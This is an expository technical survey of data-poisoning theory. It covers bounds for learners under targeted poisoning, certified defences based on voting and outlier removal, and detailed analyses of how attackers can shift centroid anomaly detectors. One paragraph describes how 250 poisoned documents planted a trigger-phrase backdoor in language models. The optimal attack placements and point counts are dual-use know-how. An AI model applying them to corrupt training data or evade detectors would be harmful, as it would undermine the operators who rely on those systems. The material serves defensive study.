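*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that the lowest probability of a mistake on the target that any learner can guarantee is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension. This result assumes that some rule in the class fits the honest data perfectly and that the number of examples, m, is at least 1/η, since with fewer examples the attacker can't change even one.

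The lower bound requires the class to contain two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. Some distribution then forces every learner's error to at least a constant times dη, or 1 percent if that is smaller. The factor d arises as in the example of the 100 kinds of request, where the attacker could confuse the learner about only one kind but could choose which one. The average-error limit of 2η does not grow with d. Ignoring constants, a linear classifier with 10,000 features may have no protection against targeted attacks once one example in 10,000 is bad.

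The learner that matches this bound divides its data into about 7ηm blocks, trains a separate hypothesis on each, and labels new inputs by majority vote. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.1 percent, it trains 700 hypotheses on about 143 examples each. The attacker can change 100 examples, which affects at most 100 votes, so the target is mislabelled only if at least 250 of the other hypotheses already mislabel it. Hypotheses trained on s honest examples can have an error of order d/s, so the fraction of inputs with that many wrong votes is at most of order dη.

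This result also limits the damage from the √m attack. An attacker who makes √m changes has a noise rate of 1/√m, so against the best learner the attack can succeed on only a fraction of inputs on the order of d/√m. For d = 10 and a million examples, that is about 1 percent, again ignoring constants. On the remaining inputs, the learner's δ is too small for the attack to work.

Targeted attacks are more damaging when no rule fits the honest data perfectly. Suppose identical requests turn out harmful half the time, and the training set has 10,000 of them. A learner that predicts the majority label is wrong half the time on honest data. An attacker who knows the target's label can nearly always make the opposite label the majority with 100 changes, so the learner is wrong almost every time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner there is a case like this, in which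 an attacker who makes on the order of √m changes to m training examples can force about twice the error of the best rule.

A randomised learner can avoid switching suddenly between labels. At η = 1 percent, for example, it could raise its probability of predicting "harmful" gradually from 0 to 1 as the share of harmful labels rises from 40 to 60 percent. An attacker who moves that share by one percentage point then changes the probability by only five. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the lowest excess error over the best rule in the class is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Their learner chooses a rule at random, strongly favouring rules that contradict few examples. A related learner keeps the guarantee even if the adversary sees its random choices in advance. Collecting more data does not remove the excess error, because for every learner there is a single distribution on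 which the attack keeps working at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

### Certifying that one prediction is correct

The dη bound covers a random target, so an operator doesn't know whether a particular prediction is safe. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner that attaches a noise rate to each prediction. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the class and the attacker has corrupted no more than that fraction of the data.

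To label a new request, the learner finds the rule that contradicts the fewest training examples among those that accept the request, and does the same among those that reject it. Suppose it has 1,000 training examples, the best accepting rule contradicts 40 of them, and the best rejecting rule contradicts 3. The learner rejects the request and certifies that this prediction is correct if the attacker changed at most 39 examples, or 3.9 percent. In that case the true rule contradicts at most 39 examples, while every rule that accepts the request contradicts at least 40, so the true rule must reject it. If both best rules contradict the same number of examples, the learner abstains.

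The protected inputs are exactly those on which the true rule agrees with every rule that differs from it on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample. No learner with this kind of guarantee can protect more inputs. If two rules within that distance of each other disagree on an input, an attacker can reverse half of the labels on which they differ, and the learner then cannot tell which rule is true.

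For linear classifiers through the origin on points spread uniformly over a ball, the share of inputs without a certificate is at most π√d(2η + s), where s allows for sampling error. With 1 percent poison, s = 0.1 percent and d = 9, the learner can certify over 80 percent of inputs. The guarantee falls to 34 percent at d = 100 and to zero at about d = 230.

Computing this certificate requires two minimum-disagreement searches for each input, which may be infeasible. Balcan and colleagues also gave a fast version for linear classifiers on log-concave data under malicious noise. An attacker who stays within the stated noise rate cannot produce a false certificate, but can lower the certified rate or make the learner abstain. An operator who blocks every uncertified request would then turn away some honest users.

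### Certifying a defence on one dataset

General bounds must allow for the worst distribution, but an operator may want to know how a particular defence performs on data like their own. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates this for defences that remove outliers and then train a classifier by minimising a convex loss. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds ηm forged examples to m clean ones, so η here is a proportion of the clean data.

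The defence uses two tests to remove outliers. The sphere test removes points too far from the average of their labelled class. The slab test measures distance only along the line through the two class averages, and removes points too far from their own class's average. The attacker can use any point that passes both tests.

The upper bound comes from considering a classifier θ fixed before the attack. Each forged point can add at most the loss of the worst permitted point, so the total loss per clean example is at most

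$$U(\theta) = \text{average loss on the clean data} + \eta \times \text{loss at the worst permitted point}.$$

If the average clean loss is 0.04, the worst permitted point has a loss of 2 and η = 0.03, then U is 0.10. The defender trains by minimising the total loss on clean and forged examples, so the trained classifier's total can't be higher than that of any fixed θ. Any θ therefore gives a valid bound, and the task is to find one with a low U.

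The algorithm starts with some classifier. In each round, it finds the permitted point with the highest loss, records U, saves the point, and adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss on the clean data and that point. After ηm rounds, the lowest recorded U is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the saved points form an actual attack. The loss from training on the clean data plus these points is a lower bound. The gap between the two bounds shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

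The bound is only approximate for future performance because it assumes that training and test losses are close and that removing outliers from the clean data has little effect on the classifier. It also doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Since the calculation requires clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage.

They first gave the defence the true class averages, which no real defender would know. On two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4 percent, even with η at 30 percent. The certified upper bounds were 7 and 10 percent.

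The IMDB film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 750 forged reviews to the 25,000 clean ones, an addition of 3 percent, raised the test error from 12 to 23 percent. The classifier used 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was favourable, so forged reviews could do a lot of damage without looking like outliers. The 23 percent was measured for one attack, and a better attack might raise the error further. The upper bound was well above 23 percent, partly because it allows fractional word counts, which no real text could have.

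When the defender had to estimate the class averages from poisoned data, the image datasets also became vulnerable. They were still safe with up to 5 percent poison, but at 30 percent the error rose from 1 percent to 40 percent on the digits and from 1 percent to 22 percent on the dogs and fish. The forged points moved the averages, which changed the outlier tests and let in points that the original tests would have removed. A detector that retrains on the traffic it accepts has the same weakness.

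### Certificates from voting

Voting over disjoint parts of the data gives a certificate for any learning algorithm, including neural networks. Each training example belongs to only one part, so changing it can affect only one vote.

Suppose an operator divides 10,000 examples into 20 parts and trains a classifier on each. For a new request, 15 classifiers vote "harmful" and 5 vote "harmless". An attacker who changes four examples can turn at most four votes, leaving the result at 11 to 9. A fifth change could produce a tie. The certificate is therefore four examples, in agreement with the formula of Hanneke and colleagues:

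$$\frac{\text{votes for} - \text{votes against}}{2} - 1.$$

If the attacker can also add or delete examples, the operator must assign each example to a part by its content. Otherwise, one insertion could shift many later examples into different parts and affect several votes.

Even a unanimous vote among 20 classifiers certifies a prediction against only nine changes to the training data. Dividing the data into more parts raises this maximum, but each classifier then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes. The certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct, only that it is stable, and a classifier that labels every input harmless is perfectly stable but misses every attack.

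This trade-off is restrictive in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which applies voting to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. When an attacker may poison both the labels and the links, the data are so sparse that they can in practice be split into only about 10 parts. Hardly any usable certified accuracy then remains against even one poisoned label or link.

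The vote count may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that one changed example is always enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the networks' internal details to calculate the most that false labels can change the vote. If, for example, every classifier in the 15-to-5 vote needed three false labels before it changed sides, the prediction would be safe against 14 false labels instead of four.

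Voting can also perform much better against a real attack than its certificate guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that manipulated 10 percent of the data on human preferences between answers used to train a language model with about a billion parameters. The attack succeeded between 9 and 47 percent of the time against a single model, and at most 3 percent of the time against a vote among 20 models. These rates were measured for only one attack, and counting votes would not certify any robustness at this scale because the poison could reach the training data of all 20 models.

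### Fractions and counts

Some of these results limit the fraction of bad data and others limit the number of bad examples, a difference that becomes important as datasets grow. The table omits the constant in the √m attack and gives the most that a unanimous vote can certify.

| Training examples (m) | Changes in a √m attack | Certified with 20 parts | Certified with parts of 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
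| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 9 (0.09%) | 9 (0.09%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 9 (0.0009%) | 999 (0.1%) |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 (0.01%) | 9 (0.000009%) | 99,999 (0.1%) |

Collecting more data does not improve the certificate if the number of parts is fixed. If the size of each part is fixed instead, the certificate grows in proportion to the data, but the last row then requires 200,000 classifiers. The certificate in that row exceeds the number of changes in a √m attack. This is possible because a vote that is reliably unanimous on honest data has an extremely small δ.

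In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The models produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. This is consistent with the theorems about fractions, which give the noise rate above which no learner can guarantee a low average error. A model with a low average error can still do anything after a phrase that almost never appears in honest text, and adding more honest text provides no examples of the right response to that phrase.

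## Counting the points needed to shift an anomaly detector

A few lines of algebra give the number of points an attacker needs to shift a centroid detector. Nelson first derived this number in his 2005 master's thesis, for a detector that never discards data, and published an analysis with Joseph in 2006. He found that the number grows exponentially with the size of the shift, which seemed reassuring, but Kloft and Laskov found that it grows only proportionally when the detector forgets old data.

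The problem came out of work on email viruses. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes a system that Nelson and his colleagues had built to spot infected computers by the messages they sent. While designing it, they never considered that its training data might contain malicious examples. Nelson analysed a ball around the mean because the mathematics was easier than for the more complicated anomaly detector the system used. He hoped to extend the results to other detectors but had not done so by 2010. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) still uses the ball as a theoretical warm-up before turning to attacks on practical systems.

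The detector starts with a centre **c**₀, the mean of n harmless points, and retrains only on points that it accepts. Kloft and Laskov keep the radius r fixed, arguing that operators usually set the threshold by hand after inspecting false alarms, and that a radius learned from the data would give the attacker a second thing to poison. The attacker again knows where the centre is and can only add data, but now supplies every new point. Such complete control is a worst case, though a quiet server at night may come close to it.

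The attacker wants the detector to accept a target **A** outside the ball. Let **a** be the arrow of length 1 that points from **c**₀ towards **A**. After i attack points, the relative displacement is

$$D_i = \frac{(\mathbf{c}_i - \mathbf{c}_0)\cdot\mathbf{a}}{r},$$

which counts only movement towards the target and measures it in radii. A target that starts 1.18 radii from the centre is inside the ball once D reaches 0.18.

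### Where the attacker should put each point

Suppose the next accepted point will have weight w in the new mean. A point **x** then moves the centre by w(**x** − **c**), and the part of this movement that helps the attacker is w(**x** − **c**)·**a**. Since the detector rejects anything farther than r from **c**, the product (**x** − **c**)·**a** can be at most r. It reaches r at only one place,

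$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{c} + r\mathbf{a},$$

where the line from the centre to the target crosses the edge of the ball. A point inside the ball uses less than the permitted distance, and a point elsewhere on the edge spends part of that distance going sideways. At 60 degrees from the line, it achieves half as much.

A single point therefore gains the attacker at most w radii, wherever the centre is. If the weights follow a fixed schedule, the attacker cannot benefit by giving up progress now for more later, so the best attack at each step is also the best attack overall.

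A long run of points in nearly the same place would look odd on a plot. Barreno and colleagues suggest that a sudden cluster near the boundary could reveal an attacker probing a detector, and the same check might catch a crude version of this attack. The centroid rule itself would miss the cluster because it evaluates one point at a time. An attacker who expects such a check can scatter the points around the line, but would need to send more of them.

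If the detector uses a kernel, the attacker's best position lies in the transformed space and may not exactly match any real request. Kloft and Laskov found that an attacker can get close enough with a moderate constant increase in the number of points. The counts below are therefore minimums, and a real attack may need somewhat more points.

### When the detector keeps everything

The k-th attack point joins n + k − 1 earlier points, so its weight in the mean is 1/(n + k). Adding up the gains from i points gives

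$$D_i \le \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The second inequality holds because each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k, and these areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln n. Solving for i gives Nelson's result:

$$i \ge n\left(e^{D}-1\right).$$

With n = 1,000, the first attack point moves the centre by about a thousandth of a radius, and the 1,000th point moves it half as far, because the detector also keeps the attacker's points and they make the mean harder to shift. Moving the centre by the first radius takes at least 1,719 points, the second about 4,700 more and the third about 12,700 more, so each radius takes e ≈ 2.7 times as many points as the one before.

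The logarithm is a very close approximation to the sum. For D = 1, adding the fractions directly gives 1,720 points. In Kloft and Laskov's proof, the recursion gives the first attack point a weight of 1/n, but the sum that follows uses the correct weight, 1/(n + 1). With the weights in the recursion, the total would be slightly larger than the logarithm and the stated bound would fail.

The initial clean data provide nearly all of the protection. Barreno and colleagues also analysed a detector with a starting position but no initial data. The attacker's first point then determines the mean by itself and moves the centre a full radius. The second point moves it half a radius, the third moves it one-third of a radius, and so on, so 11 points are enough for D = 3. With 1,000 clean points, the same shift takes about 19,100 attack points.

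### When the detector retrains only occasionally

A detector may collect points for a day and then update its centre once. Nelson's original argument covers this case. Suppose there are T retraining rounds, and let n_t be the total number of points in the mean after round t, so that n₀ = n and n_T = n + i. All the points sent in one round have to fit inside the same ball, and the attacker puts them all at the same best position. The centre then moves by 1 − n_{t−1}/n_t radii, and over all the rounds

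$$D = T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{n_{t-1}}{n_t}.$$

Multiplying the T ratios together gives n/(n + i), however the attacker divides the points among the rounds. When the product of several positive numbers is fixed, their sum is smallest if they are all equal. The attacker should therefore increase the total by the same factor in every round, and the number of points needed is

$$i \ge n\left[\left(1-\frac{D}{T}\right)^{-T}-1\right].$$

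Nelson found the best division by treating the problem as a version of the block-stacking puzzle, in which the goal is to make the top block reach as far as possible beyond the edge of a table. Each round corresponds to a block two radii long, whose weight is the number of points sent in that round. The clean data correspond to an extra weight on the outer end of the top block. With equal blocks, the overhang can grow without limit, but only logarithmically, as does the displacement of the centre.

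For n = 1,000 and two rounds, the attacker can move the centre one radius by sending 1,000 points in the first round and 2,000 in the second. Each round doubles the total and moves the centre half a radius. Sending all 3,000 in the first round would move it only 0.75 radii. The bound gives these numbers, rounded, for n = 1,000:

| Retraining rounds (T) | Points for D = 1 | Points for D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
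| 2 | 3,000 | Impossible |
| 4 | 2,160 | 255,000 |
| 10 | 1,870 | 34,400 |
| 100 | 1,730 | 20,000 |
| No limit | 1,720 | 19,100 |

No single retraining can move the centre a full radius, because the clean points always keep some weight in the mean. An attack that needs D = 3 must therefore last at least four rounds, however many points the attacker can send. Infrequent retraining gives the operator time to notice an attack, but it barely hinders an attacker who is willing to wait through ten or twenty rounds.

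### When the detector forgets

Kloft and Laskov considered the exponential result of little practical use, because a detector that never forgets gradually loses the ability to follow changes in honest traffic. Their first alternative keeps the weight of each new point at 1/n permanently:

$$\mathbf{c}' = \mathbf{c} + \frac{1}{n}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}).$$

They call this rule *average-out*, because it has the same effect as removing a point located exactly at the mean. The detector does not have to store any data, only the centre. The best position for an attack point is still on the edge of the ball towards the target, and every such point now gains the same 1/n of a radius. After i of them,

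$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

With n = 1,000, moving the centre three radii takes 3,000 points.

The two formulas are easier to compare by the weight that the original clean data still have in the mean. When the detector keeps everything, that weight is n/(n + i), which equals e^(−D) when the bound is tight. Under average-out, each update multiplies the weight by 1 − 1/n, so after nD updates it is also very close to e^(−D). In both cases, the attacker has to reduce the clean data to about 37 percent of the mean to move the centre one radius, and to 5 percent to move it three. Reaching 5 percent takes about 19n attack points if the detector keeps everything, but only about 3n under average-out, because the detector forgets old data as it updates.

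The displacement still grows linearly in i if the detector changes the weight of new points. If it gives each new point κ times the usual weight, the displacement becomes κi/n, so halving the weight has the same effect as doubling n.

### Removing a random point or the oldest

A detector that stores its n points must discard one when a new one arrives. If it discards one at random, that point is on average at the current mean, so the expected displacement is i/n, the same as under average-out. The mean can move somewhat faster or slower in a particular run.

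Discarding the oldest point is probably the most natural choice for an engineer. Kloft and Laskov say only that this rule can be handled in a similar way to average-out, since the attacker knows in advance which point will go. The progress is linear in the long run, but working through the update shows that the attack is faster. The first n points to leave are the clean ones, which lie on average at **c**₀, behind a centre that has already moved. Discarding one of them pushes the centre forward, in addition to the pull of the new point. The gain per point is therefore (1 + D)/n, and during the first window

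$$D_i = \left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)^{i} - 1.$$

With n = 1,000, the attack reaches one radius after about 694 points instead of 1,000. After 1,000 points no clean data remain, and D is about 1.72.

Once the detector starts discarding the attacker's own early points, progress settles at about two radii per window. The centre is the average of the last n points, so it lies roughly where the attacker was placing points half a window earlier. The newest point is always one radius ahead of the centre, so the attack covers one radius in half a window. An operator who uses the formula D = i/n for a detector that drops its oldest data would overestimate the number of points the attacker needs in the long run by a factor of two.

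### Removing the nearest point

The third rule discards the stored point closest to the new one. It seems like it should resist poisoning because it removes near-duplicates and keeps the stored data diverse, and it does defeat the simple attack. The attacker's first point on the edge replaces a clean one, but the second lands very close to the first and replaces it. The centre then moves only by the tiny distance between the two, divided by n, so the attack stalls.

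Kloft and Laskov devised a better attack. Every stored point has a *Voronoi cell*, the region closer to it than to any other stored point, and a new point replaces the stored point whose cell it falls into. For each cell, the attacker finds the place inside both the cell and the ball that lies farthest beyond the cell's stored point in the direction of the target. The attacker then uses the place with the largest gain across all n cells. Finding the best place in one cell means maximising a linear function subject to n linear constraints, one for each stored point, and one quadratic constraint for the ball. Standard optimisation software can do this efficiently, and a quicker test rules out many cells that cannot improve on the best gain found so far.

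As the ball moves, the cell of a clean point may end up entirely outside it. The detector would then reject any new point close enough to replace the clean point, so the clean point would stay in the mean permanently and hold the centre back. The attacker therefore tracks which cells are about to leave the ball and replaces their points first, even when another cell offers a larger immediate gain.

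Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for this attack, so they simulated it. They drew 100 starting points from a standard Gaussian distribution, chose the radius so that the detector would reject about one harmless point in a thousand, and picked a random direction for the target. They then ran the attack for 500 points, or five windows, and averaged the displacement over 10 runs. They repeated the experiment with different numbers of dimensions, from 2 to 100.

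The displacement grew linearly in every case, and the slope rose with the number of dimensions. In low dimensions, 500 points produced about the same displacement as against a detector that keeps every point, which is ln 6, or about 1.8 radii, by the formula. In high dimensions, the displacement was at least as large as against average-out, where 500 points produce a shift of five radii. Kloft and Laskov described the high-dimensional result as approaching the insecurity of average-out in their 2010 paper, and as even less secure in the 2012 version. The attack can do better than against average-out because the nearest stored point can lie behind the centre, and replacing it with a point on the front edge then shifts the centre by more than 1/n of a radius.

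Their explanation for the effect of dimension is a rough calculation of volume. Suppose each Voronoi cell is a small ball of radius ρ, and the n cells together fill the detector's ball. In d dimensions, where d stands for the number of coordinates here, volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so nρ^d ≈ r^d and

$$\rho \approx r\,n^{-1/d}.$$

Each attack point moves one stored point by about ρ, which moves the centre by about ρ/n. For n = 100, the progress per window would be 0.1 radii in two dimensions, 0.56 in eight and 0.95 in a hundred. This estimate agrees with the direction of the simulated results but is not precise. It can never exceed one radius per window, so it cannot explain a result worse than average-out, and in two dimensions it gives only half a radius after 500 points.

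The slope levels off once there are more dimensions than stored points, because the best attack point always lies in the space spanned by the stored points and the target direction. A detector with 17 million coordinates and 1,000 stored points therefore behaves like one with about 1,000 dimensions, which is still far too many for nearest-point removal to help.

The simulation tests only one attack. Kloft and Laskov proved that this attack makes the best choice at each step, apart from the adjustment for stranded points, but making the best choice at each step may not produce the best sequence. The attack's success is enough to show that the rule is insecure in these conditions. The low slopes in two or four dimensions don't show that the rule is safe there, because another attack might work better.

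### Near and distant targets

The exponential formula gives much more protection against some targets than others. For n = 1,000, the attacker needs approximately these numbers of points:

| Displacement needed (D) | Detector keeps everything | New points have constant weight (average-out) | Detector drops the oldest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 | 166 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 406 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 | 694 |
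| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

At D = 3, an attack on a detector with unlimited memory needs more than six times as many points as one on a detector that uses average-out, but at D = 0.18 it needs just 18 more. For small D, e^D − 1 is approximately D + D²/2, so the exponential and linear formulas differ by only about a fraction D/2 of the total.

An operator therefore needs to know how far outside the ball the dangerous inputs lie. A distance of 0.18 is realistic, since Kloft and Laskov measured it for the farthest class of exploits in their web traffic. The attacker's effort is correctly called exponential, but that hardly matters for targets this close. The attacker needs about 0.2n points, so the useful protection comes from the size of n.

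Barreno and colleagues point out that a smaller radius also helps, because displacement is measured in radii. Suppose an exploit lies at twice the radius from the centre, so that D = 1. If the operator shrinks the radius by a fifth, the exploit is now 2.5 radii away and the attacker needs D = 1.5. With n = 1,000, the number of points needed rises from 1,719 to 3,482 with unlimited memory, and from 1,000 to 1,500 under average-out. The attacker needs more points because each one now moves the centre a shorter distance, and the exploit is farther from the detector's edge. The smaller radius also causes more false alarms, since harmless requests between the old and new edges are now outside.

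### Memory against adaptation

Nelson himself noted that a detector with unlimited memory becomes less able to respond to regular changes in traffic as it accumulates data. He thought this made it considerably less useful.

Suppose honest traffic shifts to a new average position, by an amount small enough that the detector still accepts it. A detector that starts with 1,000 points and keeps every point needs 9,000 new ones to move its centre 90 percent of the way to the new average. It then holds 10,000 points, so the next shift takes 90,000 new points, and the one after that takes 900,000. An average-out detector with n = 1,000 needs about 2,300 points to move 90 percent of the way after each shift.

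Kloft and Laskov's compromise is a large fixed window, which slows the attack but still lets the detector adapt. At n = 100,000, an attacker who needs D = 0.18 has to send 18,000 points instead of 180. If the server accepts ten requests per second, all from the attacker, that takes half an hour instead of 18 seconds. But at the same request rate, adapting to an honest shift takes more than six hours instead of about four minutes.

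Under average-out, the attack takes 0.18n points and the honest adjustment about 2.3n. Both grow in proportion to n, so no choice of n makes the detector quick to follow honest changes and slow to follow an attacker. The update rule has no information that distinguishes the two. An operator can use a larger window where honest traffic changes slowly, but where it changes fast, the window must be smaller and an attack needs fewer points.

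## Limiting the attacker to a share of the traffic

During an attack, a busy server also receives honest requests, and those that the detector accepts tend to pull its centre back to where it started. Kloft and Laskov proved that if the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the points that reach training, this pull keeps the expected displacement to at most ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5 percent of these points can therefore move the centre by only about a twentieth of a radius on average.

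### Where the attack stalls

In Kloft and Laskov's model, each arriving point independently has probability ν of coming from the attacker, who knows the current centre and may place the point anywhere inside the ball. The other points are honest and come from a fixed distribution whose mean is the original centre **c**₀. This is malicious noise at rate ν, with the added condition that the attacker's points must look normal to the detector. Kloft and Laskov analyse the average-out rule, which gives every new point a weight of 1/n, and they assume at first that the detector accepts all honest points even after the ball has moved.

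Suppose the centre has already moved D radii towards the target. An attack point in the best position, on the edge of the ball, moves it forward by another 1/n of a radius. An honest point lies on average at **c**₀, which is now D radii behind the centre, so it moves the centre back by D/n on average. Weighting the two movements by their probabilities gives

$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\nu - (1-\nu)E(D_i)\Bigr],$$

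where E stands for the average over the random arrivals and i now counts all points, honest ones included. The pull back is zero at the start and grows with the displacement. Progress stops when the two forces balance:

$$(1-\nu)D = \nu, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

Solving the recursion from D₀ = 0 also shows how quickly the centre gets there:

$$E(D_i) = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right].$$

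The average displacement rises towards the ceiling without reaching it, and covers about 63 percent of the way in the first n/(1 − ν) arrivals. For a window of n = 1,000 and an exploit that needs a displacement of 0.18, the formula gives these approximate numbers:

| Attacker's share (ν) | Ceiling in radii | Total arrivals before success | Of these, from the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 180 | 180 |
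| 50% | 1.00 | 400 | 200 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1,590 | 320 |
| 16% | 0.19 | 3,450 | 550 |
| 15% | 0.176 | Never | – |

Honest traffic hardly slows an attacker who controls half of the arrivals. With 16 percent of arrivals, the attacker needs three times as many requests as with full control and waits about three and a half windows. With 15 percent, the average displacement never reaches 0.18.

### The critical share

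Solving the balance for ν gives the smallest share with which an attack can eventually succeed:

$$\nu_{\text{crit}} = \frac{D}{1+D}.$$

Here D is the displacement the attacker needs, which equals the distance from the exploit to the edge of the original ball. The critical share is 9.1 percent for an exploit a tenth of a radius outside the ball and 50 percent for one a full radius outside. It does not depend on the window n, although a larger window delays an attacker whose share is above the critical value.

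The attack fails when the displacement it needs is greater than ν/(1 − ν). In their own copy of the 2012 paper, Kloft and Laskov reverse the inequality in the sentence that explains this result, writing that the attack fails if the target's distance from **c**₀ is less than ν/(1 − ν). For any share below one half, such a target would lie inside the ball from the start, so the detector would accept it without an attack. Their formula for the critical share is correct, and they state the condition correctly in the 2010 conference paper.

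The balance (1 − ν)D = ν has the same form as (1 − η)ε = η, which gives Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(1 + ε). In both equations, the honest data exactly offset the forged data. Kloft and Laskov cite Kearns and Li but do not draw this comparison, and the similarity is only algebraic. The PAC limit applies to every learner with a deterministic hypothesis, whereas the critical share applies to one kind of attack on one detector. A different detector might tolerate a larger or smaller share.

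### When the average share is misleading

Like the malicious-noise model, this one leaves out attacks concentrated in a short burst. Kloft and Laskov's web server received about 14,500 requests a day. With n = 1,000, an attacker who sends 180 requests within a few seconds supplies almost all the traffic in that time and can move the centre by nearly 0.18 radii. Those requests make up about 1.2 percent of the day's traffic, well below the critical share of 15.3 percent for that displacement. The guarantee therefore holds only if the attacker's share stays below the critical value over every stretch of traffic long enough to move the centre, and such a stretch may be much shorter than a window.

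The model also assumes that honest traffic keeps the same mean. If the honest mean drifts by s radii towards the exploit, honest points pull the centre towards the new mean and the ceiling becomes s + ν/(1 − ν). For an attacker with 10 percent of the traffic, a drift of 0.07 radii raises the ceiling from 0.11 to 0.18.

Luck matters as well, because the ceiling applies to the average displacement. In a particular run, several attack points may arrive close together and carry the centre past it, and the attacker needs to get the exploit accepted only once. Kloft and Laskov proved a bound on the variance that shrinks to zero as n and i grow. For a finite window, a rough calculation that ignores the differences between honest requests gives a long-run standard deviation of

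$$\frac{1}{1-\nu}\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{2n}}.$$

At ν = 14 percent and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.01 radii. The ceiling is 0.163, so an exploit at 0.18 is less than two standard deviations away, and a patient attacker would probably reach it. With n = 100,000, the standard deviation falls to 0.001, and the attacker can't reach the same exploit in practice. A large window therefore helps against an attacker below the critical share by making lucky runs rarer.

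### Other update rules and other strategies

Kloft and Laskov describe the ceiling as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for a detector that keeps all its data, but the ceiling assumes an attacker with a limited share of the traffic, while the exponential bound assumes one with full control. If a detector with unlimited memory faces the same limited attacker, its k-th new point has weight 1/(n + k) instead of 1/n, and the recursion leads to the same ceiling of ν/(1 − ν). The attack only takes longer, and with ν = 16 percent and n = 1,000 it reaches 0.18 after about 30,600 arrivals, compared with 3,450 under average-out.

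The ceiling is also the same if the detector discards its oldest point or a random one. In the long run, a fraction ν of the stored points come from the attacker and lie about one radius ahead of the centre, while the rest lie on average at **c**₀. The centre is the mean of all stored points, so D = ν(D + 1), which again gives D = ν/(1 − ν).

This argument fails if the detector discards the stored point nearest to the new one. Honest arrivals then mostly replace other honest points, while the attacker can choose which honest points to replace. Forgeries could build up in the stored data until their share is well above ν. Kloft and Laskov left this rule out of the theorem because simulations in which the attacker supplied every new point suggested that it differs from average-out only by a constant factor. Those simulations do not establish what happens when the attacker has a limited share.

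Kloft and Laskov also consider only the attack that gains the most at each step, which may not be the best attack over a long run. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for bounding the gain of attackers who watch a learner and adapt to it. In this model, too, each new point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability. The method assigns a number λ to every possible state of the learner. If the attacker's current gain plus the expected change in λ is at most C in every state, whatever the attacker does, then the average gain over a long run cannot exceed C. This is because the changes in λ add up to the difference between its final and initial values, which is negligible when averaged over many steps.

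For the centroid detector, take the gain to be D and let λ = nD/(1 − ν). The expected one-step change in λ is at most ν/(1 − ν) − D, so the sum of the gain and this change is at most ν/(1 − ν) in every state. Therefore, no strategy can achieve a higher long-run average displacement than the simple attack, as long as the detector accepts all honest points.

In their analysis of a running mean, Bose and colleagues confine the attacker to a fixed region around the true mean, rather than a ball that moves with the estimate. Each attack point then moves the centre less as the centre nears the edge of the region. The balance becomes ν(1 − D) = (1 − ν)D, so the ceiling falls from ν/(1 − ν) to ν. An operator could get this lower ceiling by training only on points inside the original ball, which would raise the critical share for a displacement of 0.18 from 15.3 to 18 percent. However, the detector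 could then no longer adapt if honest traffic moved outside that ball.

Bose and colleagues also computed certificates for linear classifiers that learn online, and tested the certificates on pairs of image classes with 1 to 5 percent of the data poisoned. None of the three attacks they tried caused a loss above the certified limit. These certificates again limit a long-run average, so an attack could still succeed briefly.

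### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

As the ball moves towards the exploit, the detector starts to reject honest requests on the far side because they now fall outside the ball. Those requests no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted points rises, so the attack could speed up when it would otherwise stall. For example, an attacker who sends 5 percent of the traffic would supply 9.5 percent of the accepted points if the detector rejected half of the honest ones.

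Kloft and Laskov's safeguard monitors the false positive rate, the fraction of harmless points that the detector rejects. If the rate exceeds a threshold α, the operator treats this as a sign of an attack. In their 2010 report, the detector then returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating for a time.

Below the threshold, rejections can help the attacker in two ways. The detector rejects at most a fraction α of the honest points, so the pull falls from D to no less than (1 − α)D. The rejected points also tend to lie on the side away from the exploit, so those that remain have a mean slightly closer to it. Each honest point started within one radius of **c**₀, which limits this second effect to α. The new balance is

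$$(1-\nu)\bigl[(1-\alpha)D-\alpha\bigr] = \nu,$$

and the ceiling on the expected displacement becomes

$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

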